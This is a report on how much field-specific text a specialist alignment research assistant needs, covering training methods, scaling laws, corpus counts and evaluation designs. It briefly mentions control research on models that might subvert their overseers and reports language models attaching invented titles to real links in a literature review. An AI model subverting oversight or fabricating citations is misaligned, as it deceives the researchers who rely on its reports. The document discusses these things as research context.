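# How much domain text a specialist AI research assistant needs

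## What is being decided, and the ways to give a model a field's knowledge

A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a passage of text continues. The general models sold by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have learned from trillions of words of web pages, books and code, with no special emphasis on any one field. Developers usually build a specialist research assistant by adapting one of these models to a single field, so that researchers in that field can ask it about their literature, try out ideas on it or have it run experiments.

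Suppose a group with a few engineers and a fixed budget wants an assistant for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The field is young and changes quickly, and its entire literature is a tiny fraction of the text a general model has already seen. The group could gather more of the field's papers, posts and discussions (its domain text) and train a model on them. It could also build a search system over the documents, have a model write new training text based on them, or set problems for the model to practise on. All of these would draw on the same engineers and budget. The size of the corpus doesn't settle which to pick, though it is what everyone notices first.

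### Three jobs under one name

"Research assistant" covers three jobs: recalling and explaining the literature, predicting which results will hold, and carrying out research. These jobs need different things from domain text.

*ResearchQA* (2026), a test of question-answering on scientific papers, sets two conditions for recall. A reader must be able to trace every claim to evidence in the source, and the answer must include all the relevant context. A fluent, confident answer can hide a failure to meet either condition. In the experiments of *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026), the language model that graded the answers gave slightly higher marks when the assistant had no document search, even though the assistant then could not produce citations that anyone could verify. Recall therefore depends heavily on having the right documents available.

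Prediction can save money because, as *TasteVal* (2026) points out, a researcher who can foresee an experiment's outcome does not need to run it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested general models on pairs of research ideas, asking them to pick the one that scored better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even with a tool that fetched relevant papers. Newer models do better, at least on a narrower test. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models forecast the effect of 269 changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time, and its forecasts explained about half the variance in outcomes.

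Records of past experiments helped much more. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put these records into the model's input. Each record described a change somebody had tried and the gain or loss it produced. Across five research settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results (1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is no relation) rose from 0.506 to 0.774. In one setting they repeated the test with 13 models, and the weakest model with the records beat the strongest without them. Such records include the changes that made results worse, which published papers mostly leave out.

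The evidence on carrying out research is thinner. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies with agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. The questions came from unpublished conference submissions, so the agents could not have memorised the answers, and the original authors reviewed the papers the agents wrote. The agents failed, and a post on the same study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, lists creativity and judgment among the things they lacked. Giving a model more finished papers might help a little, but such papers show the choices researchers settled on and seldom the attempts they abandoned.

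### How a model learns facts from text

Training works on tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long, or three quarters of an English word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Pretraining is the long first round of this process. The model learns facts without anyone entering them, because linking Paris to France, for example, helps it predict sentences about France.

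In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process in a small model (44 million parameters) trained on biographies of invented people. The model first learned only overall statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then plateaued, and it could not recall facts about any individual until the plateau ended. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. In the paper's summary of earlier work, the recall mechanism resembles a lookup table. Attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, assemble the name; feed-forward layers retrieve the facts associated with it; and a final attention layer selects the fact that the sentence requires. The test sentences used wordings that had not appeared in training for that person, so a model that had only memorised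 sentences would have failed.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. This is a problem for small fields, where a result may appear only in two papers and a forum thread.

Storage space is much less of a problem. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters, small by present standards, can hold 2 billion bits. A corpus of 30 million tokens is about 120 million characters, or just under a billion bits as uncompressed text. The parameters also have to hold everything else the model knows, but models hundreds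 of times larger are now common.

Developers use test loss to measure how well training has gone. They keep some text out of training, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and average the results. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two measures as equivalent and argues that the other methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict the next token.

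However, Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. This later training matters a lot. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, for models anyone can download, scores on a general index of capabilities still rose with perplexity held fixed, about half as fast as the scores of the best such models. A lower loss on the field's text is a reason to expect a better assistant, but the group still has to test the assistant.

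### What each remedy changes

Some of the remedies alter the model's parameters. Retrieval leaves them alone and alters the input.

| Remedy | What the group does | What changes | What the field must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Takes an existing model and continues next-token training on domain text, often with some general text mixed in (replay) to limit the loss of general ability (forgetting) | Parameters | Raw text |
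| Specialised pretraining | Mixes domain text into pretraining from the start | Parameters, from the beginning | Raw text, and the budget for a whole new model |
| Fine-tuning | Adds a last, shorter stage of training on a small chosen dataset, often questions with answers | Parameters, with most effect on the manner of answering | Well-chosen examples |
| Retrieval | Searches the documents when a question arrives and places the relevant ones in the input | Input only | A clean, current library |
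| Synthetic expansion | Has a model write many new texts from a small corpus, then trains on them | The training text, and through it the parameters | A source corpus, and some check for errors |
| Training on scored tasks | Has the model attempt problems, scores the attempts and makes the high-scoring kind more likely | Parameters | Problems, and a scorer people can trust |

When a model is trained on raw domain text, it matters how early that text is introduced. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, some with a small share of domain text mixed in from the start and some without. They then fine-tuned both kinds on the same domain corpus of about 300 million tokens until the test loss stopped falling. Early mixing lowered the final loss by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 2.0% for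 symbolic music, and the models forgot less of their general knowledge. These gains are small, but on music the models with early mixing matched the best result of those without it using 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. The authors work at DatologyAI, which sells training-data curation, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Few groups in a small field could pay to pretrain a competitive model anyway.

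Fine-tuning can change how a model answers at low cost, but it is a risky way to teach the model facts. In the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, training on new people quickly corrupted what the model had stored about the old ones. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that facts stored in the parameters are also hard to inspect or correct, so they train models to look up many facts in an external database. Retrieval gives a group some of the same benefit with an off-the-shelf model, since the group can delete a paper from its library if the paper turns out to be wrong.

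Synthetic expansion addresses the frequency problem directly. The biography work suggests why it might succeed. A model trained on varied wordings of a fact tends to learn the fact, but repeating the same sentence may teach it only that sentence. The new text contains no more information than the original, except for what the model that wrote it added, including any errors.

The hard part of training on scored tasks is the scoring. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but most alignment research has no answer that can be checked this way. In one case in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the model being trained reads an alignment research proposal and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, and another model, Claude Opus 4.5, serves as the expert critic. Such training teaches the model the critic's taste,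 whether or not that taste is good.

### Why more text pays less and less

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to their final losses:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited training text. The constants A and B and the exponents a and b come from the fit.

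Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658 from 240 data points recovered from a published graph.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size penalty is 0.357 and the data penalty is 0.356, for a loss of about 2.53. Doubling the text to 40 billion tokens lowers the data penalty by 0.080, to 0.276. The next doubling takes another 40 billion tokens and lowers it by 0.062, and the one after that takes another 80 billion and lowers it by 0.048. Because b is well below 1, each doubling divides the data penalty by only 2^0.3658, or about 1.29. Halving the penalty takes 6.7 times as much text.

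The constants are uncertain, and the standard error on B is more than half of B. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that, on one large set of training runs, roughly halves the error inside the fitted range. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results of the 2022 work hold under three ways of counting the parameters. The slow decline does not depend on the exact values either. With the original exponent of 0.2849, halving the penalty still takes more than eleven times the text.

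The formula treats all tokens alike and assumes that each one is new. It predicts that adding a 30-million-token corpus to those 20 billion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.0002, which is too little to justify training on a field's papers. The reason to train on them is to lower the loss on the field's own text. To do that, a model usually has to see the same small corpus several times, so predicting the effect requires formulas that account for repetition.

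### When a field is data-limited

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) use "data-limited" more narrowly in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, to describe a model. They trained larger and larger models from scratch on a fixed amount of Python code, and at some size the models stopped improving because they had too little data. For a decision about spending, it is more useful to call a field data-limited if more unique domain text would improve the assistant more than the same effort spent on other remedies. "Unique" means that each token counts once, however often training repeats it. Whether a field is data-limited can differ between the three jobs and can change with the base model, the general model from which the group starts. The definition includes effort because somebody has to license the text, transcribe it or do the research that it reports.

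A field with a tiny corpus can still have enough data, since general text may already teach most of the skill. When Hernandez and colleagues trained their models on ordinary text first, a shortage of Python no longer stopped larger models from improving. In one example, a model of 40 million parameters was trained on only 300,000 characters of Python after its general training. A model of the same size without that general training would have needed about a thousand times as much Python to do as well. While Python was scarce, making the model ten times larger helped about as much as adding a hundred times more Python. They measured only loss, for one target language, on models that are small by present standards, so those ratios should not be applied to alignment. The general pattern is more likely to carry over. Baek and colleagues found something consistent with it in a test on translation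 into Japanese, where mixing in the translation data early cut the loss by about 5% when Japanese made up 0.1% of the general text, but by only about 2% when it made up 10%. Alignment papers are mostly English prose, mathematics and Python, and general models have already been trained on plenty of all three.

General text also has limits, which *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) represents with a term called the transfer gap, G. With unlimited general pretraining, the loss on the field's text would fall to E + G/f^b, where f is the amount of domain text used in fine-tuning and E and b are constants for that field. More domain text barely lowers the loss if G is close to zero, but if G is large, it keeps lowering the loss at the same slowing rate as before.

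The base model also keeps improving while the group decides. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on a held-out sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss on alignment prose may not fall as quickly. Still, a group that spends a year training a specialist has to beat next year's general model, which it could use without doing that work.

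Another way is lookup, where the model searches a library of papers. A result that appears in a single paper is hard to train into a model's parameters but easy to place in its input, so for recall, a modest library with good search can replace a great deal of training text. But search can only return what someone wrote down, and a field with every paper indexed may still have no log of its failed experiments. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that such a log matters most for prediction. It is a form of task data (problems with a way of scoring answers, or records of how research went), which collecting more finished papers would do little to provide.

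## Counting the text a field has written, with AI alignment as the example

The group's first job is to find out roughly how many unique tokens the field has produced. A rough figure is good enough. A corpus of 240 million tokens and one of 260 million call for the same plan, while one of 10 million and one of a billion probably don't. The count takes five steps:

1. List the places where people in the field publish, including the informal ones.
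2. Write down a rule for what belongs to the field, and try it on documents that played no part in writing it.
3. Remove duplicates, including near-copies such as a preprint and its conference version.
4. Convert what remains to tokens.
5. Record the date of the count, and estimate how fast the field is growing.

To do the fourth step exactly, a group runs the base model's own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, over the whole corpus. A group that has only file sizes can divide the bytes by four, since a token is about four characters long and a character of plain English takes up one byte. This rule works well on posts from LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. Harley-ml's dataset *lesswrong* contains 26,517 posts on all subjects. Harley-ml counted 96.4 million tokens in it with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The uploaded file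 is 382 megabytes, or 3.96 bytes per token.

Word counts are less reliable. The same posts contain 54.0 million words. At the usual rate of three quarters of a word per token, that would be 72 million tokens, which is a quarter too few, probably because tokenizers cut links, formulas and code into many small pieces.

### The Alignment Research Dataset

Alignment already has a public corpus, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which contains 14,271 documents: papers, forum posts, blogs, course readings, video transcripts and books. J. H. Kirchner and four colleagues assembled the first version in 2022, and volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind the website AI Safety Info, have maintained the dataset since.

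Deciding which papers counted as alignment research was the difficult part. Kirchner and colleagues started from a bibliography dating from early 2020 and added by hand only papers they felt sure about. On that list, the number of alignment papers on the preprint server arXiv appeared to be declining, even though everyone thought the field was growing. They then trained a simple classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence category, and added the papers that scored above 75%. The expanded list showed a rapid rise instead of a decline, because the hand-made list had missed recent work.

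The volunteers now use cruder rules for other sources. The code in StampyAI's *alignment research dataset* selects forum posts by their tags and includes every post from a number of blogs. It therefore misses relevant LessWrong posts that have the wrong tag and includes all of Gwern Branwen's blog, much of which is about other subjects. The code also has a command that counts the tokens, words and characters in a corpus, so a group that reruns the collection can replace most of the estimates below with measurements.

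For a quicker estimate, the file sizes of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, are enough:

| Source | Megabytes | Million tokens, at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 117 | 29 |
| Alignment Forum posts | 80 | 20 |
| Individually chosen documents | 70 | 17 |
| Selected LessWrong posts | 56 | 14 |
| Blogs | 56 | 14 |
| Selected posts from the Effective Altruism Forum | 29 | 7 |
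| Video transcripts | 21 | 5 |
| Course readings, reference sites and the journal Distill | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 440 | 110 |

The dataset's own description gives a total of 471.6 megabytes, which would be 118 million tokens, so the two figures are close.

Several things make 110 million wrong as a count of the field today. The files contain metadata (titles, web addresses, authors, dates), which probably accounts for a few per cent of the bytes. They may also contain duplicates, because posts on the Alignment Forum appear on LessWrong too. These duplicates could add at most 14 million tokens, the total for all the LessWrong posts in the files.

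More importantly, the files leave out comments, which on these forums often contain the best objections to a post. Nobody seems to have published a token count for the comments, but someone could make one from *lesswrong_260509*, a crawl of LessWrong that stores both posts and comments. The files also appear to stop around the end of 2023, and a great deal of alignment research is newer than that. The cutoff is uncertain because Hugging Face shows the files' age only in months before an unstated date.

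### Counting from the papers instead

In 2026 a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety built a newer database from papers and the citations between them, to make relevant papers easier to find. The trader first asked Anthropic's model Claude for as many AI safety papers as it could find and added existing lists, which gave about 350. The trader then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those. Claude read, summarised and tagged the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as AI safety. The collection has since grown to close to 4,000 papers, nearly all written since 2020.

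This method misses work that does not follow from the starting papers. It also covers work outside the citation system poorly. The author acknowledges that the database underrepresents blog posts, and readers soon noticed missing papers from Distill and from Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. The database is therefore a good check on the papers in StampyAI's corpus but of little use for the forums.

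A reasonable round figure for the average paper is 15,000 tokens, which gives 60 million tokens for the database's 4,000 papers, twice the size of StampyAI's arXiv file. A nine-page conference paper has perhaps 6,000 to 7,000 words before its references and appendices, or 11,000 to 12,500 tokens at the 0.56 words per token of the LessWrong posts. References alone would bring many papers close to 15,000. That average may be too low, since alignment papers often have long appendices. At an average of 25,000, the total would be 100 million.

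Posts are harder to average because their lengths vary so much. The mean in Harley-ml's dataset is 3,635 tokens. In *sfm supplemental alignment literature*, a small collection with a token count for each document, seven posts from Anthropic's blog run from 1,181 to 27,434 tokens, with a median of 3,363 and a mean of about 7,800. The same collection includes a textbook of 386,132 tokens, as much text as about a hundred typical posts. A group that estimates total tokens by multiplying the number of documents by the median length will undercount badly.

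Conference records give a smaller number of papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which defines AI safety narrowly, found that 97.1% of the safety papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at the conferences it studied appeared at mainstream venues, and the other 63 at venues devoted to ethics. That implies about 2,200 papers, or 33 million tokens. Preprints and workshop papers could easily explain the difference between this count and 4,000.

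A broad definition of the field gives a much larger count. ETO's *ai safety*, a set of statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with authors at American organisations, which was 21% of the world total. That puts the total at about 56,000 articles. At 15,000 tokens each, they would contain 845 million tokens, fourteen times the size of the Claude-read database. Most of the gap comes from the definition of the field, since no error in estimating article length could produce a difference that large.

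### How fast the literature is growing

Estimates of growth also depend on the boundary. *Whose Safety?* counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the number roughly doubled every year. Some of this growth came from the conferences getting bigger, but safety's share of all accepted papers still rose thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. A separate classification of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine-learning conferences, found a similar 2025 share of 6.1%. Those three conferences had 744 safety papers in 2025 and 999 in 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS 2026.

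ETO's broader category grew more slowly in the countries that initially dominated it. Between 2019 and 2024, American output rose by 66% (about 11% a year) and Chinese output by 365% (about 36% a year). ETO's earlier post *Still a drop in the bucket* describes an especially large jump in 2023.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) informally estimates that the field grows around 20% a year. The number of links in its annual reviews rose much faster, from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the reviewers say they also looked harder. 20% is probably the safest figure for the specialist literature as a whole, because the doubling at conferences mostly reflects mainstream researchers taking up the subject. Of the 954 safety papers from ICLR and ICML in 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or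 funder.

The conference papers also cover the field unevenly. Of the 2,328 safety papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Only 27 were about agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems, and 9 were about control, the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that might be trying to subvert its overseers. Both subjects are prominent on the forums, but a corpus built only from conference proceedings would contain almost nothing about either.

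### How much of this a general model may have seen

The web-scale corpora that companies use for pretraining also contain alignment text, along with far more ordinary talk about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured all of this AI-related text in order to remove it and test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They built a list of words and word combinations and discarded every document that matched. A mention of OpenAI or HAL 9000 was enough, and so was the word "robot" together with a word such as "dangerous".

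The list matched 9.30% of a 500-billion-token corpus, or 46.5 billion tokens. This is best read as an upper limit on discussion of AI, because Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AI misalignment and similar conflicts, and accepted many false matches to do so. One matched document was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking.

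They did not measure how much of the 46.5 billion tokens was alignment research, but the counts above limit how much it could be. Even 250 million tokens would be only about 0.5% of the matching text and 0.05% of the whole corpus. A general model has therefore been trained on a great deal of text about AI, but very little of it was written by people doing alignment research. Since most of the field's text is on public websites, the model may still have been trained on much of it.

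### Three estimates

The narrowest estimate covers core technical alignment. The Alignment Forum posts, arXiv papers and small reference sources in StampyAI's files total 208 megabytes, or 52 million tokens. The links in Arb Research's reviews can stand in for later work. There are 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025, and there would be 960 for 2026 if output grew by 20%. The links include both papers and posts, so a fair guess is 9,300 tokens each, midway between the averages for the two types. That adds 19 million tokens, for a total of about 70 million.

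The middle estimate covers AI safety more widely and includes comments. It depends on two checkable assumptions: that everything in StampyAI's files except the papers has grown by 20% a year for three years, and that the comments on forum posts contain as much text as the posts.

| Part of the middle estimate | Million tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, blogs, documents and transcripts | 140 | 81 million in the files, plus three years' growth |
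| Comments | 71 | 41 million tokens of forum posts in the files, plus the same growth |
| Papers | 60 | 4,000 papers at 15,000 tokens |
| Metadata and repeated posts | −20 | A guess |
| Total | About 250 | |

The estimate would rise to about 320 million if comments were twice as long as posts in total, and fall to about 215 million if they were half as long. Longer papers could add another 40 million, but alignment would still not be a large field under any of these changes.

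The high estimate adds the machine-learning research that alignment researchers draw on. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 56,800 papers at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, which would be 852 million tokens. Annual output had reached 12,026 papers by 2024. Two more years at that rate bring the total to 1.2 billion tokens, and adding the middle estimate, minus the safety papers already counted, gives about 1.4 billion. Including journals, older papers and statistics textbooks would raise the estimate further, and there is no clear point at which to stop adding sources.

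For comparison, researchers have built specialised models from 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience literature and from 250,000 astronomy preprints.

| Corpus | Tokens | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, low: core technical work | 70 million | Estimate from file sizes and yearly reviews |
| LessWrong posts on all subjects (Harley-ml) | 96 million | Counted with a tokenizer |
| Alignment, middle: all AI safety, with comments | 250 million | Estimate; growth and comments assumed |
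| Neuroscience literature | 1.3 billion | Size of the training corpus |
| Alignment, high: adjacent machine learning included | 1.4 billion | Estimate from numbers of papers |
| Astronomy, 250,000 preprints | 3.75 billion | Converted at 15,000 tokens a preprint |
| Web text matching a list of AI terms (Tice and colleagues) | 46.5 billion | Measured, with many false matches |
| The general corpus containing that text | 500 billion | Size of the training corpus |

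By the middle estimate, alignment has about a fifth as much text as the neuroscience corpus and a fifteenth as much as the astronomy corpus. The high estimate is larger than the neuroscience corpus, but only because it includes a billion tokens of general machine learning, which companies already have good reason to teach their models. For most decisions the group should use the middle figure, or the low one if it wants an assistant for technical alignment alone. The high figure is useful mainly for deciding what to put in a search library, where extra documents do little harm.

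### What a token count hides

The person who built the Claude-read database of 4,000 papers thinks that most of them are not substantive and that many exist to advance academic careers. This is one newcomer's opinion, but training on the whole collection would give every paper equal weight, whatever its quality. The maintainers of the AI Alignment Research Dataset warn that its LessWrong posts overemphasise doom and existential risk. Adding more such posts would raise the count but worsen the imbalance.

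The same alignment result may appear as a preprint, a conference paper, a company blog post, a forum post linking to that blog post, and a paragraph in someone's newsletter. A program that removes exact copies will keep all five. Together they contain perhaps one paper's worth of information, although the varied wording may help in training. The repetition is more of a problem in a search library, where one finding can fill the results.

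Alignment researchers also disagree about basic questions, including how hard the problem is and whether the most popular methods could ever solve it. A token count includes both an argument and its refutation but doesn't show which one the field came to accept. A reader would judge that from the dates, votes and replies. StampyAI's files record dates for documents and have fields for votes and numbers of comments, so a group that strips out all the metadata to get clean training text also removes some of the best evidence of how an argument was received. Leaving out the comments removes more of that evidence.

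Counts that rely on language models can also include documents that don't exist. Arb Research used models to filter more than 3,000 links and then checked the results by hand. After publication, a reader from AE Studio, one of the organisations in the review, pointed out that three works listed under the studio's name had invented titles attached to real links. A critique listed beside them appeared to be fictitious. A few such errors among 800 links barely affect a token estimate, but they would matter a good deal in a library that an assistant cites from.

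The largest omission is unpublished work. Arb Research left out private documents and discussions on the chat service Discord, and says its picture of the field is therefore off by an unknown factor. AI companies hold more unpublished work in internal reports and records of failed experiments. No survey of public sources can estimate how much there is, and the group could not train on it without the owners' permission.

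## Testing what a general model lacks in the field

Before collecting or training on any text, the group should test how well a general model already answers questions about the field's literature. The test requires a few hundred questions, the documents that contain the answers, and some time from people who know the field.

### The same questions, asked three ways

Each question should have an answer that somebody can point to in a particular document. The group then puts every question to the same model under three conditions, keeping the instructions and the grading the same:

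- Closed-book: the model gets only the question.
- With retrieval: a search program adds the passages it ranks highest.
- With the right passages supplied: a person who knows where the answer is adds that text by hand.

In an invented example, a model answers 248 of 400 questions correctly closed-book (62%), 324 with retrieval (81%) and 360 when given the right passages (90%). Missing knowledge accounts for the 28-point difference between the first and last scores, or 112 questions. Retrieval recovers 76 of them. Search fails on the other 36, either because the library lacks the document or because the search program ranked it too low. The model gets the remaining 40 questions wrong even when given the right passages. It lacks some skill there, perhaps in reading closely or in reasoning from what it has read, and collecting more papers is unlikely to help.

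A group with these results should set up retrieval, then improve the search, before paying for any training. Other patterns of results call for different remedies. The scores in this table are also invented.

| Closed-book | With retrieval | Right passages supplied | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 81% | 90% | Missing knowledge, most of which search can find | Retrieval |
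| 62% | 64% | 90% | Missing knowledge that search does not find | A fuller library or better search, then training on the text |
| 62% | 64% | 66% | Lack of skill | A stronger base model, or training on scored tasks |
| 88% | 89% | 91% | Very little | The general model as it is |

Some of the 40 failures will be due to flawed questions. The group can check by giving a few experts the same passages and questions. If the experts score 94%, only about 4 points of the shortfall are clearly due to the model. A passage from an alignment paper may also assume that the reader knows ten other papers, and a model that hasn't learned those will fail in a way that looks like lack of skill. Asking again with the background supplied should show whether the model lacks knowledge or skill.

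Small differences mean little. On 400 questions, a score of 62% has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

Choosing a passage to supply takes more care when the model must predict a result, because the obvious passage contains that result. *Astro2Method* (Fan, He and Nargesian, 2026) avoids this by hiding part of the passage. Its 500 questions, written from 346 astronomy papers published between January 2024 and June 2026, each describe a scientific problem and ask which of two machine-learning methods worked better on it. In the retrieval condition, models could search 1,081 papers from 2014 to 2023. In another condition, they received the source paper's description of how it processed the data, with the names of the competing methods masked.

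The 124 hardest questions came from comparisons that the source papers only partly explained. Guessing would give a score of 50% on these. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 60% when asked directly, between 56% and 61% when given the top three results from various kinds of search, and 75% when given the masked description. Two other models showed a similar pattern. The models lacked details of the particular experiment, which the masked description supplied but a library of the field's earlier papers did not.

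### Splitting the questions by date and by frequency

An average over all the questions can hide why a model fails, so the group should sort the questions by whether the source appeared before or after the end of the model's training data. If the closed-book score drops sharply for newer documents but the supplied-passage score does not, the model is out of date, and the group needs a remedy that it can update easily. If the closed-book score is also poor on older documents, either the training data did not include them or each fact appeared too rarely for the model to learn it.

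The group can estimate how rare a fact is with a method from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues' *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They checked 300 such matches by hand and found that a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. The method is crude, but it worked much better than counting documents with only one of the names, which did not predict accuracy when the two names appeared together fewer than five times.

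Few alignment findings consist of two names, so the group would have to search for a method and a key term from the result, then check the rare cases by hand. It can't search a commercial model's training data, but Kandpal and colleagues found that the counts for their trivia questions were very similar across five public corpora (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). So a count in StampyAI's corpus is probably a reasonable stand-in, except for findings that appeared only on a forum.

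Splitting 400 questions both ways leaves about 100 in each group, which gives a standard error near 5 points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop, but not to rank models.

### Why models learn rarely stated facts weakly

Kandpal and colleagues used these counts to explain accuracy. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around 10 documents in its training data were relevant, and more than 55% when around 10,000 were. People who could see the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions were not harder in themselves.

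To test whether the number of relevant documents in the training data affects accuracy, researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of the questions, and trained it again. The deletions removed about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell a great deal on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the model had never learned the answers.

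They also ran an early version of the three-way test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Adding three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program raised accuracy at every level of frequency, most of all for rare facts. When given the 300 words around the answer, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people do. The models could evidently understand text about obscure subjects but had not retained the facts.

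For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. They showed some passages once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps, and tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct words in 1,800 test sentences. Each time the model saw a passage, the probability rose immediately, and then the gain faded, quickly at first and later more slowly.

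On this account, a model learns a fact when it sees the fact again before the gains from earlier encounters have disappeared. Chang and colleagues suggest that there is a longest useful gap between encounters, and that a model will never learn a fact that comes up less often than that, however long it trains. This is a hypothesis, and the gap probably varies with the kind of fact. Two of their measurements matter for training on a small corpus. Identical copies of a passage produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about level. Cutting the amount of text in each training step to a sixteenth also made forgetting much faster. Small academic groups often train with small steps because they have fewer processors.

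Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how the amount a model can store depends on how often it sees each fact in training. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer, and trained models on nothing else. Because they had drawn the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information the models had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

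If an alignment result appears in two papers and a forum thread, and training repeats the corpus four times, training includes the result 12 times. That may be too few for even a large model to learn it. Irrelevant text makes learning harder. In tests on invented biographies, when seven eighths of the training tokens came from biographies not worth learning, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the irrelevant text. Putting a marker, similar to a website's name, at the start of each useful document reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A group could easily try this on its own corpus, though nobody knows whether it works as well on real papers.

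All three studies used models that are old or small by today's standards. The 2025 work on how models learn facts, including experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, mostly agrees with them about frequency and varied wording. Morris and colleagues estimate a higher capacity, but they used a different measure.

The pessimism about scale has held up less well. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare facts (their introduction gives 10^15 for competitive accuracy). But developers can also improve models without adding parameters. Meta's Llama 3 scored 10 points higher than Llama 2 on a test of astronomy knowledge, with both models at 70 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have repeated the deletion experiment on a current frontier model, so the group should measure how its own base model does on rare facts rather than assume the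 2022 curve still applies.

### Two tests worth copying

That astronomy test is AstroMLab-1. Ting, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *AstroMLab 1*, thought it impractical to pay experts to write thousands of doctoral-level questions. They took 885 articles from the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics*, in which invited specialists summarise their subfields, and gave each one to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, or 4,425 in all. One is about why very bright quasars become scarcer at great distances. (The correct option is that fewer of the black holes that could grow to power them had formed.)

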